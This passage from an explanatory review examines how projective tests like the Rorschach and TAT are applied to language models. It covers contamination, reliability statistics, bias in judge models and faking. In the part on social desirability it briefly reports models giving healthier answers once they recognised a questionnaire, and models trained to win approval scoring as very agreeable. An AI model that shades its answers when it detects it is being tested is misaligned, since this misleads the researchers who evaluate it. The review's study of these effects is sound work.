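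GPT-4o and Grok 3 each gave one aggressive answer and then offered a gentler alternative, such as a ritual or a dance. Csigó and Cserey think conversational habits and safety policies could explain this pattern, which a clinician might call a defence. They warn against taking any of the results as evidence of an "inner world". Their data support the more modest conclusion that chatbots can produce answers that fit the Rorschach's categories if the prompt is right.

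### What models may already know about the tests

People who take the Rorschach have usually not read its manual, but a large language model's training text may well include descriptions of the cards, common answers and guides to interpreting them. Researchers call this contamination. Wikipedia's article on the Rorschach, for example, shows all ten blots along with common answers. In Csigó and Cserey's study, GPT-4o's output included a statement that it knew the test, and the paper lists prior exposure as a limitation.

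Contamination can make an ordinary answer uninformative. A model that calls the first card a bat may have found a bat-like shape in the image, or it may have recognised a famous picture and repeated what people usually say about it. Knowledge of the scoring could also steer a model towards answers that clinicians regard as healthy. An answer that comes from recognising the picture or knowing the scoring shows only that the training text covered a well-known test, which is probably true of most large models.

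Kundu and Goswami chose the TAT partly because they thought few of its images were available online, but their own reference list links to web copies of TAT material and to a 2011 training manual for the SCORS-G. Dzega and colleagues took their 90 benchmark stories from 2011 guidelines for the same scale, so some of the stories might have been in the scoring models' training data, together with the experts' ratings. If so, the models would agree with the experts more closely on these stories than on new ones.

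None of the three teams measured how much contamination affected their results. New pictures would partly solve the problem, and Csigó and Cserey, like Dzega's team, recommend trying them.

### What the researchers could check

Researchers have tested people's SCORS-G scores against criteria outside the stories. Weber describes studies that compared the scores with psychiatric hospitalisations, suicide attempts and arrests, and with loneliness in students. Some of these comparisons found a relationship and others did not, but any of them could have produced evidence against the test.

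Dzega and colleagues could check their scorers against human ratings of the 90 stories, but they had no similar check for the 15 models that took the test. No independent measure showed that a model with a low aggression score handles aggression differently in any other task. The models' ranking could be compared with a benchmark of writing ability, but a close match would suggest that the TAT adds little to what the benchmark already measures.

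Csigó and Cserey compared Claude's counts with their own, which tested how accurately Claude counted. They had no human comparison group and no outside evidence to check the Rorschach results themselves against. Kundu and Goswami surveyed 52 people as a baseline for a separate set of moral questions, but they collected no human baseline for the TAT.

Researchers could easily check the aggression scores against fiction that the same models write in response to ordinary requests. People would rate how the characters deal with conflict, and researchers would then test whether the TAT scores predict those ratings better than the models' general writing ability does.

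## Whether the same subject gives the same result twice

A comparison of a model's TAT scores with its other fiction could fail simply because the scores change from one run to the next. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of psychological tests, treats each score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Random error has nothing to do with the criterion, so it lowers the correlation between the two. If r(xx) is the reliability of the test, r(yy) that of the criterion and r(xy) their correlation, then

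r(xy) ≤ √(r(xx) × r(yy))

This attenuation bound extends the square-root limit to criteria measured with error. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with a criterion measured without error, and at most about 0.53 with a rating that has a reliability of 0.70. A correlation of 0.40 with such a rating therefore indicates quite a strong relationship, since the true values would correlate at about 0.76.

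### Taking the Rorschach twice

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to test the same people again and correlate the two sets of scores. Lilienfeld and colleagues found these correlations for only about 40 percent of the variables in the Comprehensive System. Exner's coefficients typically ran from 0.30 to 0.90, with medians in the 0.80s or the mid-to-high 0.70s, but other researchers often got substantially lower ones.

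Sultan, Andronikof and colleagues (2006), in *A Rorschach Stability Study in a Nonpatient Adult Sample*, retested 75 French adults after about three months. The median correlation was 0.53 for a set of scores that earlier studies had also covered. Sultan and Meyer (2009), in *Does Productivity Impact the Stability of Rorschach Scores?*, report the stability of 83 scores from the same people. The number of answers that used the whole blot correlated at 0.82 across the two sessions, and the number with human movement at 0.76. The correlation was only 0.28 for the Depression Index and 0.17 for answers based on diffuse shading, the supposed sign of anxiety. With a reliability of 0.28, the Depression Index could correlate with a criterion at no more than 0.53.

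A low retest figure can mean that the score is noisy or that the people changed. In the French study, emotional and coping scores were less stable than scores for personality and thinking, a pattern that real changes in mood would also produce. In either case, an unstable score is a poor measure of a person's lasting character.

A shorter gap between tests leaves people less time to change, but they then remember their earlier answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which students wrote TAT stories twice. Their scores for need for power correlated at 0.61 when the instructions asked for stories similar to the first set, and at 0.27 when they asked for unique ones. This suggested that people make the test less reliable by trying not to repeat themselves. But a 1984 replication found the reverse, with correlations of 0.38 for similar stories and 0.52 for unique ones,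 and almost no correlation (0.02) when students got neither instruction. A model tested in a fresh conversation each time doesn't remember its earlier answers.

### Whether the stories need to agree

Researchers can also estimate reliability from a single session by checking whether the parts of a test agree with each other. This is internal consistency, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with n pictures,

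α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − ΣV(i)/V(T))

Here V(i) is how much people's scores on picture i vary, and V(T) is how much their total scores vary. If the same people score high on every picture, the totals vary far more than the separate scores and alpha approaches 1. Alpha is about 0 if scores on different pictures are unrelated, and negative if people who score high on one picture tend to score low on others.

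In 1972 Entwisle reviewed story tests of achievement motivation, in which people write about pictures and scorers count references to things like winning or doing well. Internal consistency (alpha) rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40, and Entwisle argued that a measure this inconsistent was unlikely to predict anything. Atkinson, who helped develop these tests, replied that writing about success partly satisfies the need for it, much as eating reduces hunger. The next story therefore mentions success less, and a strong motive produces scores that rise and fall from story to story. His computer simulations showed that a stable motive could produce inconsistent stories, but they assumed that writing satisfies the need.

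Reuman tested the idea on 61 male students in 1982. Among those whose scores varied most from story to story, alpha was −1.23, yet their scores correlated at 0.62 with the number of arithmetic problems they attempted. Among those whose scores varied less, alpha was 0.42 but the correlation was only 0.20.

Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008), in *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, agree that the test can work despite a low alpha but reject Atkinson's explanation. They cite a very large study that found no sign that expressing a motive in one story reduces it in the next. They suggest instead that people differ in which situations bring out a motive. One writer may see achievement in a picture of women in a laboratory, another in a picture of trapeze artists. If so, each person's scores should differ between pictures but follow the same pattern on a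 retest. They had 90 students write about eight pictures twice, two weeks apart, and corrected the scores for story length. For the last column below, they also removed each picture's average effect on the scores.

| Motive | Alpha (first, second session) | Retest correlation of totals | Stability of each person's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.38, 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Achievement | −0.02, 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
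| Affiliation | 0.20, 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The patterns repeated more than chance would allow, so some of the differences between pictures that alpha counts as error are stable. This weakens Entwisle's argument, because a low alpha can underestimate reliability, in which case it does not set the limit on validity. But correlations of 0.21 to 0.40 also leave most of the variation between pictures unexplained. The retest correlations for power and achievement do limit validity, and they were well below the 0.50 to 0.60 that the team had expected from earlier studies. Achievement scores with a reliability of 0.37 can correlate with a criterion at no more than 0.61.

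In *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013) propose calculating alpha over the scoring categories instead of the pictures. They illustrate this with seven imaginary people. Three of them get full marks on two pictures and zero on the third, and the picture with the zero is different for each person. Across all seven people, the categories correlate at 0.84 or more, while the pictures correlate at about −0.12. The new calculation produces a higher alpha, but agreement between categories is easier to get than agreement between pictures. A story about winning a race can earn points in several categories at once, so the categories would agree even if the writer thought of the race by chance.

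Whether a story test needs internal consistency depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who uses a fixed set of pictures to predict exam results needs only a total score that is stable on retesting and predicts those results. Calling a person ambitious in general requires agreement between different pictures, or at least evidence that the chosen pictures cover the relevant situations. Similarly, if a model writes a chess problem in 900 of 1,000 runs of "Write something", its disposition under that prompt is clear, but a general habit of bringing up chess would have to appear under other prompts too.

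A test can have a high alpha without measuring the trait it was meant to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that a model trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every socially desirable statement, which makes the items correlate and raises alpha.

### Longer answers and more signs

Under the Comprehensive System, people largely choose how many answers to give. Someone who gives 28 has twice as many chances to mention something morbid as someone who gives 14. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that Meyer found in 1993 that the number of answers psychiatric patients gave correlated with several indexes of pathology, from 0.25 for the Suicide Constellation to 0.60 for the Hypervigilance Index. Meyer's *Response frequency problems in the Rorschach* had attributed half of the explainable variance among raw scores to the number of answers in 1992. People in some cultural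 and educational groups give more answers, as do more intelligent people, so some people may look more disturbed merely because they say more.

The obvious correction is to divide each score by the number of answers, and Sultan and Meyer found that this made some scores more stable. But a ratio between two scores can be less reliable than either score. In the French data, the retest correlation was 0.61 for answers with active movement and 0.55 for those with passive movement, but only 0.34 for the ratio of active to passive. The ratio contains the errors of both counts, and it can swing widely when the denominator is small.

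Other psychologists tried to control the number of answers during the test. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman introduced a set of 45 inkblots and allowed exactly one answer per card. *The Validity of the Holtzman Inkblot Technique* used the same rule. Clinicians largely ignored his test, despite its good research record. They showed little more interest in Meyer's later proposal to keep Rorschach's ten cards and ask for two answers to each.

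The Rorschach Performance Assessment System, published in 2011, is less strict. Examiners ask for two or perhaps three answers per card, encourage people who give only one to give another, and take the card back after four. *A Comparison Between Comprehensive System and an Early Version of the Rorschach Performance Assessment System* examined 241 records from young outpatients. Average scores were similar under both procedures, but the newer one produced fewer very short records. This matters because record length can affect how often the test misses disordered thinking or wrongly reports it (Dean, Viglione and colleagues, 2007).

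Comparisons between language models have the same problem. In Csigó and Cserey's Rorschach study, GPT-4o gave more answers with human-related content than Grok 3, but these made up a slightly smaller share of its answers (47 percent, compared with 50 percent for Grok 3).

For stories, a researcher can count violent images per 1,000 words. A model with six images in 1,200 words has a rate of 5, while a model with three in 400 words has a rate of 7.5, despite its lower count. This works if the count grows in proportion to length. For things that usually occur once per story, such as a happy ending, the share of stories that have one is a better measure.

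Schultheiss and colleagues used a more flexible correction. They calculated how many references to a motive would be expected in a story of a given length, and scored each story by its difference from that number. Students who typed their stories wrote about 36 percent more words than those who wrote by hand, and their raw scores were generally higher. After the correction, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Researchers testing language models should still report length separately, because training may itself make a model write more, and the correction would hide that.

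### Resampling, rewording and new versions

A model's answer can change because the software sampled different tokens, the researcher worded the prompt differently, or the developer changed the model. Resampling shows how much answers vary when the prompt and the model stay the same. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation entirely, since small differences in how computer chips order their calculations can change the result.

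Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Lin describes a 2025 study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. When two options are nearly equal, a small change in probability is enough to reverse a forced choice. Forced choices can therefore exaggerate the effect of rewording, and its effect on open-ended answers has to be tested separately.

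In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per prompt from each model. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality, then split the variation in both measures by source.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
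|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | about 11% |
| Resampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The share for prompts depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten made only minor changes to the basic request, such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes. Five others used strategies meant to affect the answers, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas, so 36 percent is probably too high an estimate for harmless rewording. Longer ideas also tended to get higher originality scores (a correlation of 0.35), but correcting for length didn't substantially change the ranking of the models.

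These percentages also make it possible to work out how reliably a test would rank the models. If every model gets the same prompts, the general effect of a prompt cancels out. Reliability is then

V(model) / (V(model) + V(combination)/p + V(resampling)/(p × s))

where V is the variance from each source, p the number of prompts and s the number of answers per prompt.

| Test given to each model | Reliability for originality | Reliability for number of ideas |
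|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| One prompt, 100 answers | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Ten prompts, one answer each | 0.95 | 0.92 |

One answer to each of ten prompts is better evidence of a model's disposition than 100 answers to one prompt. Repeating one prompt averages out only the random variation between answers, while using more prompts also averages out the model's peculiar reactions to particular wordings.

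The figures are high partly because the 12 models were so different. Versions of the same model may differ much less. If the variance between models were an eighth as large and everything else stayed the same, the reliability for originality would fall to 0.69 with ten prompts and to 0.30 with 100 answers to one prompt.

A researcher can study how a model changes between versions by giving both versions several wordings of a prompt and sampling each combination of version and wording many times. Suppose two versions each write 50 stories for each of three wordings, 300 stories in all. The invented figures below are average numbers of violent images per 1,000 words.

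| Prompt | Old version | New version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a story." | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| "Tell me a story." | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| "Please make up a story." | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The spread among the 50 stories in one cell measures the variation from resampling. If its standard deviation is 3, the standard error is about 0.4 for each cell average and about 0.6 for the difference between two cells, so a gap of 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The row averages show the effect of wording, and the column averages show that the update made no difference overall. However, the effect of the update depends heavily on the wording here. A researcher who used only the first two prompts would have concluded that the new version writes more violent stories. With only three wordings, even the finding of no overall difference is weak, and a real study should use more.

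The 300 stories are also not 300 independent tests of the update. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends methods that treat answers to the same prompt as a group, because ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is.

Lin also advises researchers to record the model version, the date and the sampling settings, since providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. A new version is effectively a new subject, so averaging its answers with the old version's would mix two sets of dispositions. With open-weight models, researchers can avoid this by keeping the same weights. With a commercial service, they can run a few fixed prompts many times at the start and end of a study. If the answers differ by more than resampling can explain, the service has probably changed, though the cause may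 be new hidden instructions rather than new weights.

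## How open-ended answers are scored

Before anyone can measure how much answers vary, a person or another model has to turn the text into numbers. Suppose someone looks at a Rorschach card and reports two dancers in red hats. A scorer using the Comprehensive System must decide, among other things, whether the shape or the colour mattered more to that answer, which the person may not have made clear. The code is FC if the shape mattered more and CF if the colour did.

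Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2002), in *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System*, describe how the scorer enters the codes in a grid with one row per answer, then adds up the columns to get the summary figures. An interpreter then decides what these figures mean. Garb, Wood and colleagues (2002), in *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice*, list FC as a supposed measure of emotional control, so a decision about how to code "a red hat" can affect what the interpreter concludes about someone's emotions.

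Researchers score a language model's stories in much the same way. They write a rubric, or set of scoring rules, and a person or a judge model applies it to each story. The researchers then average the scores and give the average a name such as "aggression".

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check a scorer's judgments by having a second person score the same answers. For example, two people who read the same 100 stories might each flag ten as violent, but flag only five of the same ones.

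| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 stories, which sounds impressive. But most stories get no flag from either scorer, so two people who flagged ten stories each at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here p(o) is the observed agreement and p(e) is the agreement expected by chance. Random scorers would both flag a story 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time and both leave it unflagged 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so p(e) is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which means the scorers achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

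The same 90 percent agreement can yield a much higher kappa. If each scorer flagged 50 stories and they agreed on 45 of the flags, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. It can also be no better than chance, since a scorer who never flagged anything would agree with A on 90 stories and get a kappa of zero.

Kappa becomes unstable when a code is very rare. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a code that occurs once across 20 Rorschach records of 20 answers each, where chance agreement is 0.995. Kappa is 1 if both scorers spot that answer and 0 if only one does.

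For numerical scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation. It compares the differences between the people tested with the disagreement between their scorers. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement.

### How closely Rorschach scorers agree

Psychologists long accepted Exner's statement that every score in the Comprehensive System reached a reliability of at least 0.85. *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, a 1996 critique, argued that nobody had adequately demonstrated agreement between scorers for most of the scores.

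Acklin and colleagues tested how closely scorers agree in a 2000 study described by Lilienfeld and colleagues. Two graduate students with at least three years of practice scored records from 20 patients and 20 other people. The median intraclass correlation across about 95 scores was in the low 0.80s, but correlations for individual scores ranged from about 0.20 to 1.0, and about half were below 0.85. The Schizophrenia Index reached only 0.45 in one group and 0.56 in the other, and a measure of distorted perception reached 0.62 and 0.66.

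Acklin's team considered any agreement above 0.60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept that level for research comparing groups, but doubt that scores with agreement below 0.80 should decide anything about an individual. No subtest of the Wechsler intelligence scale for adults falls below 0.90. In *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System*, Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2001) added that no one knew how well psychologists agreed in everyday practice.

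Meyer had pooled 16 published studies in 1997 and found a more favourable average kappa of 0.86. His critics objected mainly that he had estimated kappa from published percentages of agreement, and that he had measured agreement on groups of related codes, which could hide a badly scored code among good ones. The 2002 study addressed both objections. Kappas calculated directly from the data came within 0.06 of those from his formula, and the team reported agreement for each score separately. The last three rows below come from records in which the researchers replaced some of the codes with random wrong ones.

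| Scorers | Records | Median intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Students, many still in training | 66 | 0.85 |
| Experienced researchers | 65 | 0.96 |
| Clinicians who had attended Exner's workshops | 19 | 0.97 |
| Hospital clinicians, rescored by researchers | 69 | 0.95 |
| Random errors in 10% of answers | 57 | 0.95 |
| Random errors in 20% of answers | 57 | 0.89 |
| Random errors in 30% of answers | 57 | 0.82 |

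Meyer and colleagues also showed that samples of 20 records, the size Acklin used, produce unstable and often lower estimates. The two sides' data still conflict less than their conclusions do. Acklin's scorers were graduate students, and their average reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.80 are close to the 0.82 that Meyer's students achieved. Practised scorers do better, and Pignolo and colleagues (2017) cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Meyer that found good or excellent agreement for many scores. The data in the fourth row partly answer the question about everyday practice, but they come from one hospital, where the two researchers who did the rescoring also worked.

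In the last row, three answers in ten were miscoded at random, but the median was still 0.82 because random errors tend to cancel out in the totals. Two scorers could each record three FC answers and three CF answers without agreeing on any of them, and their totals would still match. At the level of individual answers, average kappa in the most heavily corrupted records was only 0.66. This matters a lot to an interpreter who builds a theory on a single answer, such as a butterfly with ripped wings, but not much to someone who uses only the totals.

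Scoring errors that always go in the same direction do not cancel out. One person in the student sample gave eight answers with sexual content. One scorer coded the secondary content of all eight as human body parts, while the other coded it as anatomy. That person's record alone reduced the reliability of the anatomy score for the whole sample from 0.86 to 0.61.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

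In that case a second scorer exposed the problem. If both scorers had misread the rule in the same way, they would have agreed perfectly on a wrong score.

Handwriting analysis shows that judges can agree without being accurate. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports figures from an earlier review. Different judges' measurements of features such as slant have an average agreement of 0.85. Graphologists' conclusions about the writers correlate at 0.42, and even untrained people's conclusions correlate at 0.30. But when everyone copies the same text, a generous estimate of how well handwriting predicts personality is only 0.12. The judges share beliefs about handwriting that are mostly false.

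In a 1967 experiment, Loren and Jean Chapman investigated where such beliefs come from, using the Draw-a-Person test, in which the examiner infers traits from a person's drawings (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, *Illusory Correlation*, 2015). They first asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which traits. Ninety-one percent linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82 percent linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence, although many earlier studies had failed to find these links. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired with descriptions of the people who had supposedly made them, such as "suspicious of others". They had arranged the pairs so that no feature went with any trait, but the students reported noticing the same links as the clinicians.

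A 1969 follow-up examined which Rorschach answers people took as signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Most clinicians named answers such as those about feminine clothing or the anus. Students who saw answers paired with descriptions of the people giving them also found those signs, even though the correlation between the answers and descriptions was exactly zero.

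Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a 1976 study of a widely used personality questionnaire, Dowling and Graham paired the names of its scales with descriptions of behaviour that had no real connection to them. Undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

King and Koehler traced the effect to the meanings of words. They gave people who knew nothing about graphology 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile. Large writing suggests a large ego, and participants saw that connection even though the researchers had paired samples and profiles at random. In a further experiment, the researchers built in correlations of almost 1, some of which reversed the expected link, so that large writing went with modesty. After the researchers allowed for these correlations,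 participants' judgments still leaned towards what graphologists claim.

Watts and colleagues explain that people give too much weight to cases where two things occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 patients draw unusual eyes and 16 of those are suspicious. A clinician will remember the 16. But if 24 of the other 60 patients are also suspicious, the rate is 40 percent in both groups, and unusual eyes don't help identify suspicious patients. To find this out, the clinician has to count patients with both features, with only one or the other, and with neither.

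Scorers are most at risk of seeing a false link when they treat an answer as a sign of some other trait. Csigó and Cserey remark that masks and costumes would suggest suspicion in a patient, which seems natural, but that is not evidence that the link is real. Judge models could have the same weakness, since they learned word associations from human writing. A researcher could test for it by giving a judge model the Chapmans' task, with stories and character descriptions paired at random, and checking which links it reports.

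### A profile that fits everyone

Researchers sometimes turn scores into a written profile and ask whether it seems right. Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) showed why this is a bad test. Forer had 39 psychology students fill out a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later gave each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," most of them from an astrology book sold at news-stands.

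On a scale from 0 to 5, 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or 5 for revealing their basic characteristics. The class average was about 4.3, and students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements. Their ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. When Forer read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

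Most of the statements were true of most of the students, but the students mistakenly treated this as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Forer argued that a test needs a variety of confirmed predictions that distinguish one client from another.

Descriptions of language models can also be too general to test a method. "Helpful and articulate, but inclined to avoid conflict" would suit nearly every chatbot, so a developer who recognised their own model in it would learn nothing about the method that produced it. A better test is to write profiles of five models, remove the names and ask people who know the models to match them up. Random matching gets one of the five right on average, and all five right only once in 120 attempts. Allowing many guesses also makes lucky hits likely. Ten independent guesses, each with a 10 percent chance of fitting by luck, will produce at least one hit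 about 65 percent of the time.

Garb and colleagues argue that a doubtful test can mislead clinicians even if they rely on it only when it matches the interview and the patient's history, a practice clinicians often consider safe. In their view, an invalid score that happens to match will make clinicians more confident without good reason, and one that doesn't match may lead them to doubt a correct conclusion. In the studies they cite, psychologists who received projective results on top of other information often became less accurate, though the drop was not always statistically significant.

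### When the scorer is a language model

Using language models as judges makes it practical to score thousands of answers, and boredom is less likely to affect their scores than those of human raters. But judge models often favour long answers and text that resembles their own. When a judge model compares two answers, the order in which they appear can also change the verdict. Scoring each pair in both orders exposes this order effect, but the other two biases are harder to separate from real differences in quality.

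A judge's reliability depends on what it scores. Siefert and colleagues' untrained models, for example, rated emotional tone much better than investment in relationships. Agreement between judges also depends on the number of possible labels. Three judges choosing from many topics will rarely agree by chance, so the 63 percent agreement among Kwon and Zou's labellers is better than 63 percent would be on a yes-or-no question.

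Small changes to a rubric can also change the results substantially. The question "Does the story contain violence?" doesn't specify whether to count a storm that drowns a sailor or a war that ended before the story began. A human scorer may ask for clarification, but a judge model normally answers without asking. If a scorer flags 12 percent of stories with one wording and 30 percent with another, readers need the exact wording to interpret either figure.

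Shared training is a deeper problem, since the judge and the model under test have usually learned from much of the same web text and are sometimes the same model. If both treat a certain kind of polished, hopeful story as good writing, the judge will not identify it as a habit of the model under test. Relabelling a sample with other developers' models, as Kwon and Zou did, is a sensible check, but it cannot reveal a bias that all the models share.

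Some simple arithmetic shows why researchers shouldn't choose judges because they agree with each other. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the true value, a bias that it shares with other judges and an error of its own:

score = T + B + E

Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the true value T, a bias B that the judges share, and an individual error E, all independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. Two judges' scores then correlate with each other at (1 + 1) / 2.5 = 0.80, but each correlates with the truth at only 1/√2.5, or 0.63. Adding more judges of the same kind averages out E but not B, so even the average of a thousand judges cannot correlate with the truth at more than about 0.71. Two judges with the same amount of individual error but no shared bias would agree less, at 0.67, yet each would correlate with the truth at 0.82. Choosing the pair with the higher agreement would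 therefore mean choosing the less accurate pair.

A judge's mistakes can also swamp a rare behaviour. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 stories are violent, and the judge flags 90 percent of violent stories and 5 percent of peaceful ones. It will flag 18 violent stories and 49 peaceful ones, 67 in all, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If the researcher knows both rates, this can be corrected:

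true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is 0.02, the right answer.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model also writes 20 violent stories in 1,000, but its stories are longer and give the judge more chances to make mistakes, so the judge flags 8 percent of the peaceful ones. The judge then flags about 96 of the second model's stories and 67 of the first's, and a researcher might wrongly report that the second model writes violent stories more often.

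### A scoring procedure that others can trust

Researchers can guard against most of these errors by deciding how to score before they see the results. They can draft the rubric using practice answers, add examples of borderline cases, then finalize the wording and discard the practice answers. If a judge model will do the scoring, they should also decide on its version, instructions and sampling settings in advance. Someone who writes the rubric after reading the real answers can easily find the pattern they expected, as the Chapmans' students did. If the rubric turns out to have a serious gap, the researchers should revise it, rescore every answer and publish both sets of results.

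The scorers should be blind to which model and which condition an answer came from. To do this, someone replaces the names with random codes, shuffles the answers and removes phrases in which a model names itself or its developer. A judge model should see each answer in a new conversation so that one score cannot influence the next. Blinding is never complete, because style also reveals the model. Kwon and Zou's classifier could usually identify a model's family from a single text, and a judge may be able to do the same.

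The shuffled pile should also contain answers to the same prompts from a control model, which is a comparable model without the training in question. If the judge finds hostility just as often in the control model's stories, the score is not evidence that the training caused the hostility. Researchers can add some answers with a known score, such as a plainly peaceful story and the same story with a murder in it, to confirm that the judge can tell them apart. They can also include a few duplicates to check how consistently the judge scores the same text.

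People then need to check a subsample, and two of them should score it independently to measure the kappa between them. If it is only 0.5, the rubric is probably too vague, and a judge model that agrees with one of them at 0.5 is doing about as well as anyone could expect. They should check each model's answers separately, since error rates may differ between models.

Choosing the subsample at random works badly for rare behaviours. In the example with 20 violent stories among 1,000, a random 100 would contain about two of them. Checking all 67 flagged stories plus a random sample of the 933 unflagged ones works better, but it can still miss cases. If people read 200 of the unflagged stories and find no violence, as many as 1.5 percent of the unflagged stories could still be violent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would be about 14 stories in addition to the 18 that the judge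 caught. When a conclusion depends on a few rare answers, people may have to read nearly all of the stories.

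## Whether ambiguity hides what is being tested

Careful scoring cannot correct for subjects who shape their answers to make an impression. A questionnaire item such as "I feel hopeless about the future" makes its purpose plain, so anyone who wants to look healthy knows what to answer. An inkblot gives no such clue, and Murray had examiners introduce the TAT as a test of imagination. Defenders of projective tests have long considered this disguise the tests' main advantage over questionnaires, because people who don't know what an examiner is measuring should find it hard to control the result.

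But people may be able to fake a test they hardly understand. Someone who wants to look psychotic on the Rorschach may need only a rough idea of how psychotic people talk, and doesn't need to know that scorers distinguish FC from CF responses.

### Faking illness on the Rorschach

In 1980 Albert, Fox and Kahn asked people to fake paranoid schizophrenia on the Rorschach. Some of the fakers had information about the role and the others improvised. Rorschach experts judged the faked records alongside those of real psychotic patients, without knowing which were which. The experts could not detect either group of fakers, and they called the informed fakers psychotic significantly more often than they did the real patients.

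This result is evidence against the idea that ambiguity hides what is being tested, but it may cast even more doubt on the experts' judgment. Judges who see more psychosis in actors than in patients may not be very good at recognising it in anyone.

By 1989 there were fewer than 15 studies of faking on the Rorschach, although many commentators had called it less vulnerable to faking than other personality tests. Some of the studies were also small. Overton (1984), in *An examination of naive and role informed faking on Rorschach performance*, divided 30 students into three groups. With ten people per group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is very large, more than about 1.3 standard deviations. The stakes can be high outside the laboratory. Batchelder (1994) points out in *Detecting Malingered Psychotic Symptoms with the Rorschach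 Projective Technique* that criminal defendants may try to avoid prosecution by appearing mentally ill.

A later study was more favourable to the test. Researchers gave 48 people both the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire with built-in scales for detecting dishonest answers. Those scales marked 13 people as faking. The 13 gave more dramatic Rorschach answers than the other 35, but did not differ from them on the scores that distinguish psychotic from non-psychotic people. This could be because dramatic content affects a reader's impression more than it affects the scores. A faker who reports a bleeding bat may still see the bat where everybody else does, so the answer does not count as distorted perception.

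However, the questionnaire detected these fakers, and anyone who faked without being detected would have ended up in the honest group. Finding no difference in a group of 13 is also weak evidence that none exists.

The TAT does not seem any safer from faking. Holmes reported in 1974 that people could deliberately keep their own traits out of their stories and fake other traits. Hiding traits matters most for the claim about disguise, but the Rorschach experiments above tested only whether people could pretend to be ill. Someone with a problem to hide can say little and stick to obvious answers without knowing how the test is scored.

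### Social desirability in models

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. A language model can show this bias without caring what anyone thinks, because assistant training rewards answers that people rate highly. *GenPT* cites a 2025 study by Bhandari and colleagues in which models with this kind of training typically scored very high on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

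High scores alone don't establish a bias, since a model trained to be agreeable may be describing its behaviour accurately. Answers that change when only the setting changes are better evidence. For example, in one study that treated chatbots as therapy patients, some models recognised a questionnaire when they were given the whole thing at once, and gave healthier answers.

The GenPT team tested whether projective methods avoid this problem, using 30 personas, or characters that a model is instructed to play. Fifteen were anime characters whose personality types came from a fan database. The other 15 were people with mental-health problems, drawn from a set of 1,338 profiles that include ratings for depression and suicide risk. The team gave the model each persona's background and told it to stay in character, but left out the ratings.

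The team generated new pictures to avoid ones that models could already recognize. They had first shown Gemini a traditional TAT picture, and it identified the picture as card 12F and listed common interpretations. The reply also mentioned GenPT by name, so Gemini must have had some information about the project, and this was not a clean test of what was in its training data. After psychologists and art students reviewed the materials, the team had 28 story pictures, 13 inkblots and 97 sentence openings. Each persona got eight pictures, ten inkblots and 20 openings.

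The persona first answers the test. A second model, the interpreter, then scores the answers, and a "diagnostician" turns the scores into a verdict, such as a depression level from 0 to 3. The team tried three small models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Intern-S1-mini) as interpreter and diagnostician, and gave all three the same answers to score.

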